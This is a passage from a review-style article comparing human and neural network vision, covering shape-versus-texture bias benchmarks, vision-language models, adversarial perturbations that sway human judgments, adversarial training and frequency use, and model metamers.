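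ResNet-50 scored 17 percent and a standard vision transformer 24 percent. A transformer of the same size from SigLIP, a family of models trained to match pictures with text, scored 78 percent, although it was slightly less accurate on ImageNet than the standard transformer. The best networks came close to the human score. Networks that process only small patches scored between 1 and 6 percent, so the joins between pieces are not enough to identify the answer.

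Adversarial training and training on stylised pictures both raised shape bias but made little or no difference to the anagram score. The networks' anagram scores correlated with their shape bias at 0.64, which leaves more than half of the variance unexplained.

The best networks depended on connections between distant parts of the picture. Doshi and colleagues tested this in DINOv2, a high-scoring transformer trained without labels. When they let each patch in the middle layers draw information only from its neighbours, the score fell sharply. Blocking only the connections between neighbours had little effect.

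The anagram score also correlated more strongly than shape bias with results on Subramanian and colleagues' masking test (0.83 against 0.55). A correlation of 0.55 corresponds to 30 percent of variance, close to the 29 percent that bandwidth explained in the earlier study. The direction of the anagram score's correlation is unclear, because Doshi and colleagues report that higher scores go with greater "bandwidth" and treat this as human-like, but the human channel is narrower than the networks'.

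The test has only 72 pairs of anagrams, so a score near 78 percent has a standard error of about 5 points. The anagrams also look like paintings. Models trained on captioned web images probably had many paintings in their training data, while ImageNet contains few. Part of the difference in scores between these models and networks trained only on ImageNet may therefore reflect how much of their training data was in that style.

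### A rebuilt benchmark

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, asked 88 people to identify the shapes or textures in the original cue-conflict images. Their agreement was 0.29 for the textures and 0.73 for the shapes, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. People may answer with the shape because they can't tell which texture a picture contains.

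The networks also performed poorly. With all 1,000 ImageNet labels available, they named the shape in only 4 percent of the images and the texture in 21 percent. The original analysis doesn't show this because it includes only the 16 test categories.

Kim and colleagues built a new set of 6,000 images that show shape and texture separately. Ten categories, such as clocks and hourglasses, are easy to recognise by shape, and ten others, such as strawberries and brain coral, by texture. Agreement between people rose to 0.98 for shape and 0.80 for texture.

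They also measured sensitivity to each cue separately:

sensitivity = (1/N) · Σ 1/rᵢ,

where N is the number of images and rᵢ is the position of the correct label in the network's ranking of all its labels for image i. A network scores 1 for an image if the correct label comes first, and 1/2 if it comes second. Two networks with the same shape bias can have very different sensitivities. One that recognises 8 percent of shapes and 2 percent of textures has the same ratio as one that recognises 80 and 20 percent.

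On the new images, the standard ResNet-50 had almost no preference between texture and shape. Texture accounted for 49 percent of its combined sensitivity to the two cues, compared with 77 percent on the original benchmark. Across 32 versions of ResNet-50, those with greater sensitivity to both cues tended to be more accurate on ordinary photographs.

This benchmark measures something different from the original. It never puts shape and texture in conflict in the same picture, and it tests them with different categories, so the result depends partly on whether clocks are easier to recognise than strawberries. Kim and colleagues also validated the benchmark by checking whether training methods had the effects they expected, so its agreement with those expectations is less informative. Still, the three critical studies together make it hard to argue that standard networks ignore shape. Compared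 with people, these networks seem to depend more on intact local structure and to make poorer use of the overall arrangement.

### Vision-language models

In *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?*, Gavrikov, Lukasik and colleagues (2024) gave the original cue-conflict images to vision-language models and asked which of the 16 categories best described each one. Shape bias ranged from 53 to 74 percent, well above ResNet-50's 22 percent but below humans' 96 percent. Shape bias was about the same when the models wrote short captions instead. The models, which included GPT-4V and Gemini Pro Vision 1.0, dated from 2023 and early 2024, so these figures may not hold for current systems.

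Much of the preference for shape comes from the image encoder. CLIP, the encoder in many of the models, had a shape bias of about 60 percent on its own. Adding a language model changed this by between −9.5 and +7.4 points. Optimising the wording of the prompt could also move one model's shape bias down to 49 percent or up to 72 percent without much loss of accuracy. It was often easier to push models towards texture than towards shape.

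CLIP also behaved more like people than standard networks did in other tests. When Burgert and colleagues weakened one cue at a time, CLIP matched people more closely than the other models did, and related encoders did well on the anagrams. On Kim and colleagues' images, three open versions of CLIP showed a clear preference for shape, although the original benchmark had given inconsistent results for them.

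In *Evolution of Low-Level and Texture Human-CLIP Alignment*, Hernández-Cámara, Jaén-Lorites and colleagues (2025) tested an open version of CLIP at many points during its training. Its texture bias was strongest early on and then declined, and noise harmed its accuracy less and less.

Another kind of agreement with people declined over the same period. The researchers gave the model pairs of original and distorted pictures, then measured how much its internal descriptions changed and compared this with how bad the distortions looked to people. The correlation between the two measures peaked early in training and then fell. It closely followed the model's texture bias during training, with a correlation of 0.85. These trends come from training a single model, so they do not establish a common cause, but they show that a model can become more like people in one respect and less like them in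 another.

### Does a shape bias protect against attack?

In a cue-conflict image, such as a cat with elephant skin, people can see the texture clearly but give it different weight than networks do. An adversarial perturbation of 4/255 adds no visible elephant skin to a cat. Even a network that relied entirely on outlines would have to compute them from pixel values, so an attacker could follow the gradient to disrupt that computation.

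The results for CLIP fit this reasoning. CLIP has a shape bias of about 60 percent, but *Contrastive Spectral Rectification* reports that perturbations of only 1/255 reduced its accuracy on ImageNet to zero. Subramanian and colleagues' most shape-biased standard networks were also easy to fool, but their attack was very strong. Its budget was about 25/255 if pixel values run from 0 to 1, so it could have hidden smaller differences between the networks.

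Some ways of increasing shape bias do give a little protection. Kihara and colleagues' edge-trained network was more accurate than the standard one under attacks of up to 1/255, but they make no claim about larger attacks. It was less accurate on unaltered photographs, at 69.7 percent compared with 73.9 percent.

How a network is trained can matter more than the shape bias that results. In *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training*, Gowda, Jain and colleagues (2026) used language models to guide image classifiers in two ways. One method made the similarities between pictures resemble those between written descriptions of their categories. The other passed the image features through a fixed piece of a language model. Both made the networks rely more on shape, but the second was often more useful against stronger attacks, while the first improved accuracy on clean pictures more.

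Adversarial training raises shape bias on the original benchmark, and Doshi and colleagues found that the bias grew with the size of the perturbations used in training. But the networks' anagram scores did not improve, and Kim and colleagues found no significant change in preference on their new images. Adversarial training may therefore raise shape bias by making networks less responsive to texture, without making them better at recognising shape.

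Bandwidth also complicates the link between shape bias and robustness. Across all 76 of Subramanian and colleagues' networks, those with narrower channels tended to have a stronger shape bias, but channel width did not predict robustness to attack. Among the adversarially trained networks, the three channel properties explained 66 percent of the variance in robustness, and networks with wider channels were more robust. As these networks' channels moved further from the human one, the networks became more robust and, on the original benchmark, more shape-biased.

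## Do images made to fool standard networks also sway people?

Neither contrast sensitivity nor shape bias fully explains why people ignore adversarial perturbations. Both explanations are also based on the assumption that people do ignore them. A perturbation may sway someone slightly towards the network's wrong answer even if they still see a cat in the photograph, and ordinary viewing would not reveal this. Since 2018, several groups have looked for such an effect.

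### A glimpse of a perturbed picture

In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) made the task hard enough for people to make mistakes. Their 38 participants saw each photograph for 63 or 71 milliseconds, then high-contrast noise for a fifth of a second. They then pressed one of two buttons to classify the photograph as cat or dog, spider or snake, or broccoli or cabbage. The short exposure leaves the later stages of the visual system little time to send signals back to the earlier ones, so human vision should work more like a standard network, in which signals travel only forwards.

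Any attack on a person has to be black-box, so the researchers attacked ten convolutional networks at once, expecting a perturbation that fooled all ten to be more likely to fool another system. The perturbations were limited to 32/255, which was large enough for viewers to notice the change. Two other networks that were not used to make the perturbations correctly labelled only 6 to 17 percent of the perturbed pictures.

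A perturbation could cause errors simply by making a picture harder to see. To control for this, Elsayed and colleagues turned each perturbation upside down before adding it to the photograph. Flipping mirrors the orientation of the gratings, and the light and dark patches no longer line up with the object, but the perturbation keeps its size and its energy at every spatial frequency. Flipped perturbations almost never changed the two further networks' answers.

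People made more errors with the original perturbations than with the flipped ones, although the evidence was weaker for spiders and snakes than for the other two pairs. Only 22 of the 35 people who judged cats and dogs were less accurate with the original perturbation. Because the two versions have the same perturbation spectrum, contrast sensitivity and the width of the human channel can't explain the difference on their own. The difference depends on how the perturbation lines up with the picture.

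Another condition offered no correct answer. For example, participants saw an image of an aeroplane perturbed towards "dog" and had to choose between cat and dog. The perturbation budget was slightly larger, at 40/255. Participants chose the targeted category more than half the time for all three pairs. A general loss of image quality would not favour one wrong answer over the other. The bias was clear when people answered quickly but not significant when they answered slowly.

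These perturbations were four to eight times as large as the 4/255 and 8/255 that researchers commonly use against networks. Elsayed and colleagues judged that the pictures generally did not fool viewers who had unlimited time. The experiment therefore left open whether a fainter perturbation has any influence under normal viewing.

### Guessing the machine's answer

In *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, Zhou and Firestone (2019) told participants that a machine had given surprising answers to some pictures, and gave them unlimited time to guess which answer it had given. Many of the pictures were "fooling" images, meaningless patterns that a network confidently labels as an object. For example, the network labeled an orange-yellow blob a "bagel".

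Participants saw 48 fooling images, each with two labels to choose from. They picked the network's label 74 percent of the time, and 98 percent of them picked it more often than chance. When they had to choose among all 48 labels, 88 percent still did better than chance. Results were similar when the instructions asked what the picture was without mentioning a machine. Zhou and Firestone concluded that human intuition predicts a network's mistakes better than most researchers had thought.

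Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020) objected in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* that the share of people who beat chance is a poor measure of how often they agree with the network. With 48 pictures and 48 labels, someone guessing at random would match the network about once. Zhou and Firestone counted anyone with two or more matches as agreeing, along with half of those with exactly one. By that rule, about 45 percent of people guessing at random would count as agreeing with the network. The average participant matched it on about 10 percent of the pictures, compared with 2 percent by chance, and none of the 335 people in the two 48-label experiments matched it on half of them.

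Dujmović and colleagues suspected that people were using crude features such as colour to rule out unsuitable labels. For example, one fooling image contains a bright orange curve, and the network labels it a volcano. If the other options include a computer keyboard and a penguin, "volcano" is a sensible guess. The researchers therefore replaced the random alternatives with labels for objects that share the visible feature, here "lighter", "missile" and "table lamp". Given four options, people chose the network's label 49.8 percent of the time with random alternatives and 28.5 percent with the competing ones; chance was 25 percent. The network was more than 99 percent confident in its label with all 1,000 ImageNet categories available.

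The choice of images mattered as much. For each of ten categories, a separate group of people picked the fooling image that looked most like the category and the one that looked least like it. People agreed with the network well above chance on the first set and below chance on the second, although the network's confidence was equal for both. Dujmović and colleagues also made new noise-like images to fool two ImageNet networks, and people agreed with the networks at chance level on every one.

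The researchers tested whether people agree more with networks on images that fool many networks, since such images might contain something that all visual systems respond to. They used 20 images that ten networks labelled with high confidence and almost complete agreement. Two networks chosen at random gave the same label more than 90 percent of the time, but a network and a person did so only about 10 percent of the time when the alternatives were competitive.

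Firestone reviewed Dujmović and colleagues' article for the journal *eLife*, and his reply appears in the comments published with it. The earlier study had set out only to refute a claim that fooling images are "totally unrecognizable to human eyes". Firestone argued that a diet on which nearly everyone loses some weight is not totally ineffective, however little each person loses. This defence works for the narrow claim, but it does not support a stronger conclusion that people and networks recognise objects in similar ways, because the agreement depends so heavily on which pictures and labels the experimenter selects. Dujmović and colleagues also chose the competing labels by their own judgment, to make the task difficult, so 28.5 percent is no more a natural measure of agreement than 74 percent.

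Most of these pictures have little in common with a faintly perturbed photograph. Zhou and Firestone did test some altered pictures, including photographs with a patch of visible noise in one corner and handwritten digits with changed pixels. For the digits, the answer choices excluded the original number. Dujmović and colleagues calculated that participants matched the network on 16 percent of these trials, compared with 11 percent by chance.

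Zhou and Firestone doubted that anyone could find the gibbon in the famous panda picture. They thought the limits of the eye, such as its sensitivity to contrast, might explain this, rather than a difference in how people and networks recognise objects. Dujmović and colleagues replied that eyesight can't be the main explanation, because networks also make strange mistakes when an object's colour or pose changes, and people see those changes easily. That is a good argument about networks' mistakes in general, but it does not show whether people respond to a faint perturbation.

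### Two versions of the same photograph

*Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) tested faint perturbations directly. The whole 2018 team took part, so the study continues their earlier work and is not an independent replication.

They began by reanalysing the brief-exposure experiment. Averaged over the three pairs of categories, people made 4 to 9 percentage points more errors with the original perturbations than with the flipped ones (95 percent confidence interval). But the flipped control has a weakness, because a perturbation computed for a particular photograph may cover the details that distinguish a cat from a dog, while the upside-down version covers something less important.

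To check this, the researchers showed pictures of cats and dogs to a new group online without a time limit. The error rate was 13.5 percent with the original perturbations and 8.9 percent with the flipped ones. The 4.6-point difference is within the range for brief exposure, so hidden detail may explain some, and perhaps much, of the 2018 effect. Hidden detail less easily explains the pull towards "dog" in a picture of an aeroplane.

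The new experiments used smaller perturbations, made by attacking six networks together, with budgets of 2, 4, 8 and 16 out of 255. Participants saw two versions of the same photograph side by side for as long as they liked, and answered a question such as which one looked more like a cat. Since both versions showed the same object, recognising it did not help them choose. Nearly 400 people took part online in each of three tests.

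| The two versions | What the comparison rules out | What could still explain a preference | Average bias above 50 percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| A cat perturbed to raise the networks' confidence in "cat", and the same cat perturbed to lower it | Confusion about a strange question | One version may be sharper and so look more like a cat | 3 to 5 points |
| An omelette perturbed towards "cat", and the same omelette with that perturbation flipped left to right | Differences in the perturbation's size or spectrum | The unflipped perturbation may distort the picture more visibly | 5 to 7 points |
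| An omelette perturbed towards "cat", and the same omelette perturbed towards "truck" | A fixed preference for one version, whatever the question | People may interpret the odd question in different ways | 5 to 7 points |

The ranges in the table are 95 percent confidence intervals, averaged over the four budgets. Each test used four targets, and the bias was above chance for all four.

Blur could affect the result of the cat-against-cat test. If raising the networks' confidence also sharpens the fur, people might prefer that version without sharing any of the networks' more specific sensitivities.

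Flipping the perturbation partly solves this problem because it keeps the spectrum and overall strength the same. A left-right flip is also a stricter control than an upside-down one, because the left and right sides of a photograph tend to resemble each other more than the top and bottom. But flipping moves the perturbation, which can be easier to see in one place than in another. When the researchers asked about distortion, people did say the unflipped versions looked more distorted, though a further analysis indicated that they had not based their choices on this.

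The cat-against-truck test gives the strongest evidence. Participants were asked to choose the more cat-like picture in some blocks of trials and the more truck-like one in others. Someone who always preferred the sharper or less distorted picture would choose the same one for both questions, and so follow the perturbations only half the time. To do better, a person's choice has to change with the question. A perturbation towards "truck" may well add straight edges that people associate with trucks. That would still count as evidence, because the experiment was looking for features that people and networks share.

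### How large is the effect?

With perturbations limited to 2/255, participants followed the perturbation on 52 percent of trials in tests such as cat against truck. A network not used to make the perturbations followed them on 85.3 percent. Chance was 50 percent, so the network exceeded it by nearly 18 times as much as people did.

The human effect is statistically reliable only because so many people took part. Each person judged 96 pairs, not counting attention checks. If the pairs were split equally among the four budgets, each person judged 24 at the smallest one. 52 percent of 24 is about 12.5, half a trial more than guessing would give. One person's score on 24 pairs has a standard error of about 10 percentage points, five times the size of the effect. Averaging over nearly 400 people reduces the standard error to about half a point.

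Inattention is unlikely to explain the gap, although it would pull people's scores towards 50 percent. If people were as sensitive as the network when they paid attention, they would have had to guess on about 94 percent of trials to score 52 percent. The attention checks also excluded people who failed to pick out an ordinary picture of a cat. Veerabadran and colleagues consider inattention a minor factor and attribute most of the gap to real differences between people and networks.

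The bias grew with the perturbation budget, as we would expect if the perturbations caused it. The biases of individual pictures roughly followed a bell curve, so the overall bias does not seem to come from a handful of unusual pictures. Obvious changes, such as texture added to a plain sky, were no more effective than subtle ones.

A picture's effect on a network was a poor predictor of how strongly it would affect people. Across the three tests, the correlation between a picture's effect on people and its effect on a network not used to make it was between 0.13 and 0.29. On average, the pictures therefore sway people and networks in the same direction, but one that strongly affects a network may barely affect a person. The shared direction is still surprising, and Veerabadran and colleagues warn that even a weak bias could matter if someone used it on a large population.

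Dujmović and colleagues had already made a similar point about the 2018 experiment. Human accuracy fell by less than 10 percent, while networks confidently misclassified the same pictures.

### Perturbations that follow edges

Veerabadran and colleagues next compared perturbations made with convolutional networks to those made with self-attention networks (vision transformers). Both types of network were trained on the same photographs and were about equally accurate on ImageNet. In separate cat-versus-truck style tests, people's choices matched the convolutional perturbations on 51.5 percent of trials and the self-attention ones on 52.5 percent, a difference that could be due to chance.

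A direct comparison gave a clearer result. The researchers used each kind of network to perturb the same photograph towards the same category, with a budget of 16/255, and asked 396 people which version looked more like the category. People chose the self-attention version more often, and the 95 percent confidence interval for the difference was 10 to 13 percentage points.

The self-attention perturbations looked more structured and tended to follow the contours of the original photograph. To measure this, the researchers smoothed each perturbation while preserving its strong edges, ran a standard edge detector over it, and counted the edge segments. The self-attention perturbations contained significantly more edges. People also tended to prefer the version with more edges, but the correlation was only 0.16, so edges account for less than 3 percent of the variance and are at best a small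 part of the explanation.

Both versions in this comparison targeted the same category. The researchers ruled out differences in brightness and contrast, but people may still have preferred pictures with more visible structure, whatever the category. The researchers could test this by asking which version looks more like an unrelated category.

The self-attention networks also had a slightly stronger shape bias, 46.9 percent compared with 41.7 percent. Veerabadran and colleagues suggest that reliance on shape makes a network's perturbations more effective on people. The evidence for this is weak, because it comes from only two kinds of network whose shape bias differed by about five points.

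Elsayed and colleagues also noticed changes to edges in 2018. In an informal look at their images, they saw that some perturbations broke up an object's contour, especially with medium-frequency ripples across it, while others strengthened contours or changed textures. They gave no frequencies in cycles per image, so it is hard to say whether the ripples fell inside the human channel of about 28 to 56 cycles. Because edges depend on phase, a perturbation's spectrum would also leave out much of what makes these perturbations effective.

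### What a retina-like blur does to the perturbation

In both the 2018 and the 2023 study, the researchers put a layer that imitates the eye in front of the networks they attacked. The eye sees the most detail at the centre of gaze and progressively less further out. A perturbation that depends on fine detail near the border of a picture might fool a network but would be invisible to someone looking at the middle.

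Elsayed and colleagues modelled the smallest separation at which the eye can tell two points apart as

r = min(αθ, β),

where θ is the angle from the centre of gaze, α sets how fast the separation grows, and β is its upper limit. The cutoff frequency of the blur at each point is inversely proportional to r. The filter multiplies the amplitude of a grating of frequency f by e^(−(f/f_c)²), where f_c is the cutoff. It therefore keeps 37 percent of the amplitude at the cutoff and only about 2 percent an octave above. In effect, the layer is a low-pass filter that gets stronger towards the edges of the picture.

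The filter blurs the network's input but not the perturbation, which it influences through the gradient. As with a blurring defence, the gradient favours coarser detail, here mainly away from the centre. But both studies took the sign of the gradient at each step, which restores some fine detail. The final perturbations are therefore likely to have relatively more coarse structure than those of an ordinary attack, without being purely low-frequency.

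Zhou and Firestone saw the layer as a limitation of the 2018 result because it built features of human vision into the attack. Elsayed and colleagues themselves suspected the layer was important. In one example, a perturbed image of a cat looked less like a dog to them when they left the layer out.

In the 2023 experiments, however, Veerabadran and colleagues found no reliably strong increase in people's bias when they added the layer, and they describe it as not essential. This may be because their participants had unlimited time and could look straight at any part of the picture, so the blur no longer matched what they saw.

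A separate step of the attack may be another reason. To allow for different screens and viewing distances, the researchers made perturbations that still worked after random rotation, shifting and shrinking to as little as half the original width. A 256-pixel-wide picture shrunk by half is only 128 pixels wide, which is too few for straight stripes finer than 64 cycles per image. Even without the retina-like layer, this requirement makes the attack less likely to produce perturbations that depend on the finest octave. Neither study varied the frequencies of its perturbations directly, so it is still unknown how much coarse structure contributes to the human bias.

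### Choosing and seeing

People can show a bias in a forced choice without the picture looking different to them. Elsayed and Mozer (2024), in *Images altered to trick machine vision can influence humans too*, report that participants typically felt their choices were arbitrary. When Veerabadran and colleagues showed people a single perturbed picture and asked what it was, they made relatively few mistakes even at a budget of 16/255.

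A simple model shows how both results can be true. Suppose each version of the omelette image produces some evidence for "cat" in the viewer's visual system, and that evidence varies randomly from moment to moment with a standard deviation of 1. The viewer picks whichever version produces more. If the perturbation raises the average evidence for "cat" by only 0.07, the viewer will choose the perturbed version 52 percent of the time. The evidence for "omelette" is far stronger in both versions, so the viewer still sees an omelette. The average evidence for "cat" would have to rise by about 1.5 for the viewer to match the network's 85.3 percent.

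Zhou and Firestone make a related distinction between appearing like something and appearing to be it. A cloud can look like a dog without anyone taking it for one. A standard classifier must assign a label from its list, so its output can't show this difference.

The answer options also affect what an experiment can detect. The labelling task described in *A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (2026) has a "cannot tell" button because, without one, an experimenter can't separate recognition from lucky guesses on badly degraded pictures. In the paired tests, lucky guesses average out at 50 percent, so they can't produce a bias. If those tests had included the button, many participants would probably have pressed it, and a small bias would have been harder to find.

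Gaziv and colleagues used a less sensitive test and found no such bias. Their participants saw a picture for 200 milliseconds and chose among nine animal categories, including the correct one. Perturbations made with a standard network did not move people's answers towards the target category, even at an L2 norm of 30. Veerabadran and colleagues' budget of 16/255 allows a maximum norm of about 28 in their pictures, so the amount of change was similar. However, Gaziv and colleagues offered the correct answer as a choice and made their perturbations with one network rather than six.

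Adversarial images might affect people's brain activity even when they don't change people's answers. Han, Yoon and colleagues (2019), in *Representation of white- and black-box adversarial examples in deep neural networks*, scanned 14 people while they judged whether successive pictures belonged to the same broad category, animate or inanimate. Accuracy was 97.5 percent for clean pictures and between 96.6 and 99.2 percent for pictures with adversarial or random noise, with no significant difference. The researchers then measured how similar the pictures were to one another in the brain and in the network VGG19, and compared the two patterns of similarity. The brain's pattern for adversarial pictures resembled the network's pattern for clean ones, but the brain's pattern for randomly noisy pictures did not.

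Han and colleagues suggest that early visual areas register adversarial noise and that later processing corrects for it. It is hard to be confident in this because the brain's pattern for clean pictures did not significantly resemble the network's pattern for the same pictures either, although that should have been the easiest match to find. The task was also so easy that it was unlikely to reveal a small bias.

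A smaller study suggests that such images do not sway people. Zhang, Duan and colleagues (2018), in *Dissociable neural representations of adversarially perturbed images in convolutional neural networks*, scanned the brains of three people, one of them an author. Activity in the early visual areas largely matched what people saw. Perturbed photographs produced patterns like those of the originals, while meaningless noise that AlexNet labelled as the same objects did not. With only three participants, the study could easily have missed an influence as weak as the one in the paired tests.

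More recent experiments use pictures that people find ambiguous or that change their answers outright. *Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs* (2025) describes pictures made to fall on the border between two of a network's categories, such as bird and monkey. People disagreed about many of them, and the researchers used models fitted to individual participants to steer those participants' choices. Weak evidence should influence people more in ambiguous pictures than in a clear photograph.

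Perturbations within a budget of 8/255 may also sometimes change what a person sees. *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (2025) reports attacks of this size on a classifier that combines several resolutions of the same picture. Observers overwhelmingly labelled one perturbed house as a road, and consistently saw a perturbed sea as a mountain. These are selected examples from CIFAR-100, whose pictures are only 32 pixels wide and show little detail. The classifier was also not a standard network, and Gaziv and colleagues likewise obtained large changes in people's answers once they used robust networks to make their perturbations.

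## Does adversarial training make a network see as people do?

Adversarial training teaches a network to keep its answer, as people do, when an attacker changes a picture slightly. The procedure does not require the network to recognise objects by the same features as people. Researchers have looked for a closer match to human vision in the spatial frequencies that robust networks use, and have shown people pictures made with these networks.

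### Do robust networks rely on lower frequencies?

Yin and colleagues added single gratings to the small test images of CIFAR-10. Each grating had an L2 norm of 4, which changes a typical pixel value by about 18/255. An adversarially trained network made far fewer errors than a standard one on high-frequency gratings, but more on those with the very lowest frequencies. When the researchers added strong random noise confined to the lowest frequencies, the standard network made less than half as many errors as the adversarially trained one.

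Everyday image damage shows the same trade-off. Adversarial training raised average accuracy from 70 to 82 percent on pictures with speckle noise, and from 73 to 82 percent on blurred ones. But accuracy on foggy pictures, where the damage is mostly coarse, fell from 90 to 73 percent.

Perturbations against the robust network also changed, from a flat spectrum to one with its energy concentrated at low frequencies, like that of a natural image.

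Li, Ortega Caro and colleagues (2023), in *Robust deep learning object recognition models rely on low frequency information*, measure this preference in two ways. The first is the half-power frequency, below which half of a perturbation's energy lies. The second is the reversal frequency, which comes from hybrid images that combine the coarse structure of one picture with the fine detail of another. Raising the boundary frequency between the two adds more of the coarse picture, and at the reversal frequency the network is equally likely to name either picture. A low reversal frequency means that a little coarse structure is enough to determine the network's answer.

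A standard network trained on grey CIFAR-10 pictures had a reversal frequency of about 8.4 cycles per image, compared with about 5.9 for a network also trained to imitate the responses of mouse visual cortex. The half-power frequency of the perturbations was about 14 cycles per image for the standard network and about 10 for the other. Random pixel noise, which has a flat spectrum, would give about 13, so the perturbations against the standard network were slightly finer than noise.

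Li and colleagues compared seven adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks with six standard ones. Both frequencies were lower in the adversarially trained networks, and fooling a network tended to take a larger perturbation when its half-power frequency was lower.

The account fits ImageNet less well than CIFAR-10. Li and colleagues built a series of networks with a fixed blurring layer in front, and plotted their accuracy on corrupted pictures against their reversal frequency. On CIFAR-10, most other networks lay close to the curve, except those trained specifically to handle corruption. On ImageNet, the networks lay further from it. They suggest that some of the reliable features in larger pictures are not low-frequency.

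Maiya and colleagues found that adversarial training shifted networks from high to low frequencies only on CIFAR-10, and they reject the idea that it does so generally. On ImageNet, standard networks already favoured low and middle frequencies, and adversarial training concentrated the gradients there even more. It also made the networks harder to attack at every frequency without changing the overall pattern across frequencies.

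They also trained ImageNet networks with more weight on low-frequency perturbations, which made the networks more robust but less accurate on clean pictures. But robustness fell steeply when the low half of the spectrum got 90 percent of the weight, apparently because the middle frequencies then got too little.

Li's and Maiya's groups both found that adversarial training on ImageNet shifts perturbations towards lower frequencies. Their findings conflict less than they seem to, because they differ mainly on the frequencies of perturbations in standard networks.

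### Why does masking give a different answer?

Subramanian and colleagues found that adversarial training made a network's channel wider and less like the human one. They compared versions of ResNet-50 trained with ten L2 budgets, from 0 (standard training) to 5. As the budget grew, accuracy under attack rose and accuracy on ordinary pictures fell. The channel also tended to widen, though the widest one they report belongs to the network with a budget of 1.

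The three channel properties explained 66 percent of the variance in these networks' robustness, but three unrelated measurements would explain about a third of the variance among ten networks by chance. Width and peak sensitivity to noise were each significantly related to robustness on their own, so the link is probably real, though its strength is uncertain.

A network can have a wider channel and still favor low frequencies. Perturbation spectra and hybrid images compare frequencies with one another, while masking tests each band separately. A network could rely mainly on low frequencies and still fail when moderate noise covers any of several bands.

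The noise in the masking test was also much stronger than the perturbations used in training, which had an L2 norm of at most 5. In a 224-pixel colour image, even the weakest noise, with a standard deviation of 0.02, has a norm of about 8, and the strongest has a norm of about 62. Random noise does less harm than a computed perturbation of the same size, but adversarial training doesn't guarantee robustness at these strengths.

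Low contrast may explain part of the widening. The masking test used low-contrast pictures, and a network trained to ignore faint patterns may also ignore a faint object. Yin and colleagues cite earlier work in which adversarial training cut accuracy on CIFAR-10 pictures with the most severe loss of contrast from 86 to 55 percent. Low contrast probably isn't the whole explanation, because Gavrikov and Keuper corrected for poor accuracy on low-contrast pictures and still found a link between wide bands and robustness in their adversarially trained networks.

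The evidence from individual artificial neurons is slightly more favourable. In *Increasing neural network robustness improves match to macaque V1 eigenspectrum*, Kong, Margalit and colleagues (2022) found the grating to which each unit responded most strongly, then compared the distribution of preferred frequencies with that of cells in the primary visual cortex of macaques. ResNet-50 scored 0.763 for similarity with standard training and 0.817 with adversarial training, where higher scores mean a closer match. ResNet-18 scored 0.771 and 0.790, a difference smaller than the variation between repeated measurements. Both kinds of network still had many units that preferred the finest gratings, at 56 cycles per image, while macaques have few such cells.

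Adversarial training changes which frequencies a network uses, but it does not give the network the narrow, mid-frequency channel that people show in masking experiments. If it makes networks more human-like, the improvement must come mostly from something other than frequency use. Shao and colleagues similarly argue that a change in frequency use is more likely a by-product of learning human-like features than the main source of robustness.

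### Small changes that people do see

Perturbations made with a standard network barely affect what people report seeing, but Gaziv and colleagues found that those made with a robust network can change it completely.

The researchers used a standard ResNet-50 network and others adversarially trained with L2 budgets of 1, 3 and 10. The 119 participants, recruited online, saw each animal picture for 200 milliseconds at about 6 degrees of visual angle. The researchers mixed in pictures of plain circles and triangles to estimate how often participants answered carelessly, then corrected the results for this.

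At a perturbation budget of 30, untargeted perturbations from the network trained with a budget of 3 led people to choose a category other than the original about 90 percent of the time. Random guessing among the nine labels would miss the original 89 percent of the time, so people identified the original animal about as often as they would have by chance. Perturbations targeted at a particular category led people to choose it 60 percent of the time, compared with 11 percent by chance.

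A norm of 30 is only about 23 percent of the typical distance between two ImageNet photographs. To check whether any change towards another animal would have the same effect, the researchers blended each picture with a photograph from the target category, keeping the change within the same limit. The blends did not move people's answers above the baseline. The robust network's changes therefore shifted people's answers much more efficiently than blending did.

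The method also worked on pictures unlike the network's training data. When applied to photographs from the internet and social media, the perturbations moved 55 percent of answers to the target category. The researchers could also target two categories at once, and the resulting pictures often contained recognisable features of both.

People and robust networks still differed in sensitivity. Perturbations typically had to be about twice as strong to cause the same error rate in people as in a second robust network, which the attacker had not used. Some perturbations between these strengths change the network's answer but not the person's, so adversarial images still exist for these networks, although the perturbations are larger than before adversarial training.

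More adversarial training did not always make a network match people more closely. The network trained with a budget of 1 produced less effective perturbations than the one trained with a budget of 3. Raising the budget to 10 did not clearly improve the match with people, and the resulting untargeted perturbations had less effect on people's answers relative to the size of the perturbation.

### Are people fooled, or has the picture changed?

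The correct answer for an adversarial image is normally the original object, because people still see it. This standard no longer works when most people report a different object. If a perturbation has turned a dog's face into a convincing frog's, a viewer who answers "frog" is describing the picture accurately.

The effect of viewing time supports this interpretation. Gaziv and colleagues found that people's errors hardly changed as viewing time increased from 100 to 800 milliseconds. But in Elsayed and colleagues' 2018 experiment, the bias was clear only when people answered quickly. More time should reduce mistakes caused by haste, but it should not stop people from seeing an object that the picture really depicts.

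The experiments that started from random noise support the same conclusion. People chose the target category 70 percent of the time, and there was no original animal that they could have mistaken for the target. What they recognized had come from the network, although for some categories the picture was not convincing.

Gaziv and colleagues call these perturbations "wormholes" between categories because a picture of a different animal is surprisingly close in L2 distance. But the L2 norm measures only how much the pixel values change, so a perturbation of norm 30 concentrated in one small patch could remove an eye or add one.

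"Altered" therefore seems a better description than "fooled" for most of these pictures. A stricter test would give people unlimited time and let them describe the picture in their own words, since choosing from nine labels can hide that a picture looks odd. The experiment still shows that a robust network responds to many features that people also use, far more than a standard network does.

### Model metamers

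An adversarial image contains a change that affects the network's response but not people's. Conversely, two pictures can be equivalent to a network but look completely different to a person. Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, searched for such pictures.

A model metamer is an image that produces nearly the same activity as a given photograph at a chosen stage of a network. To make one, the researchers started with random noise and repeatedly adjusted its pixels to reduce the difference in activity at that stage. Once the activity matches there, it also matches at every later stage, so the network gives both images the same label. If the network ignores only what people ignore when they recognise objects, people should be able to name the object in the metamer.

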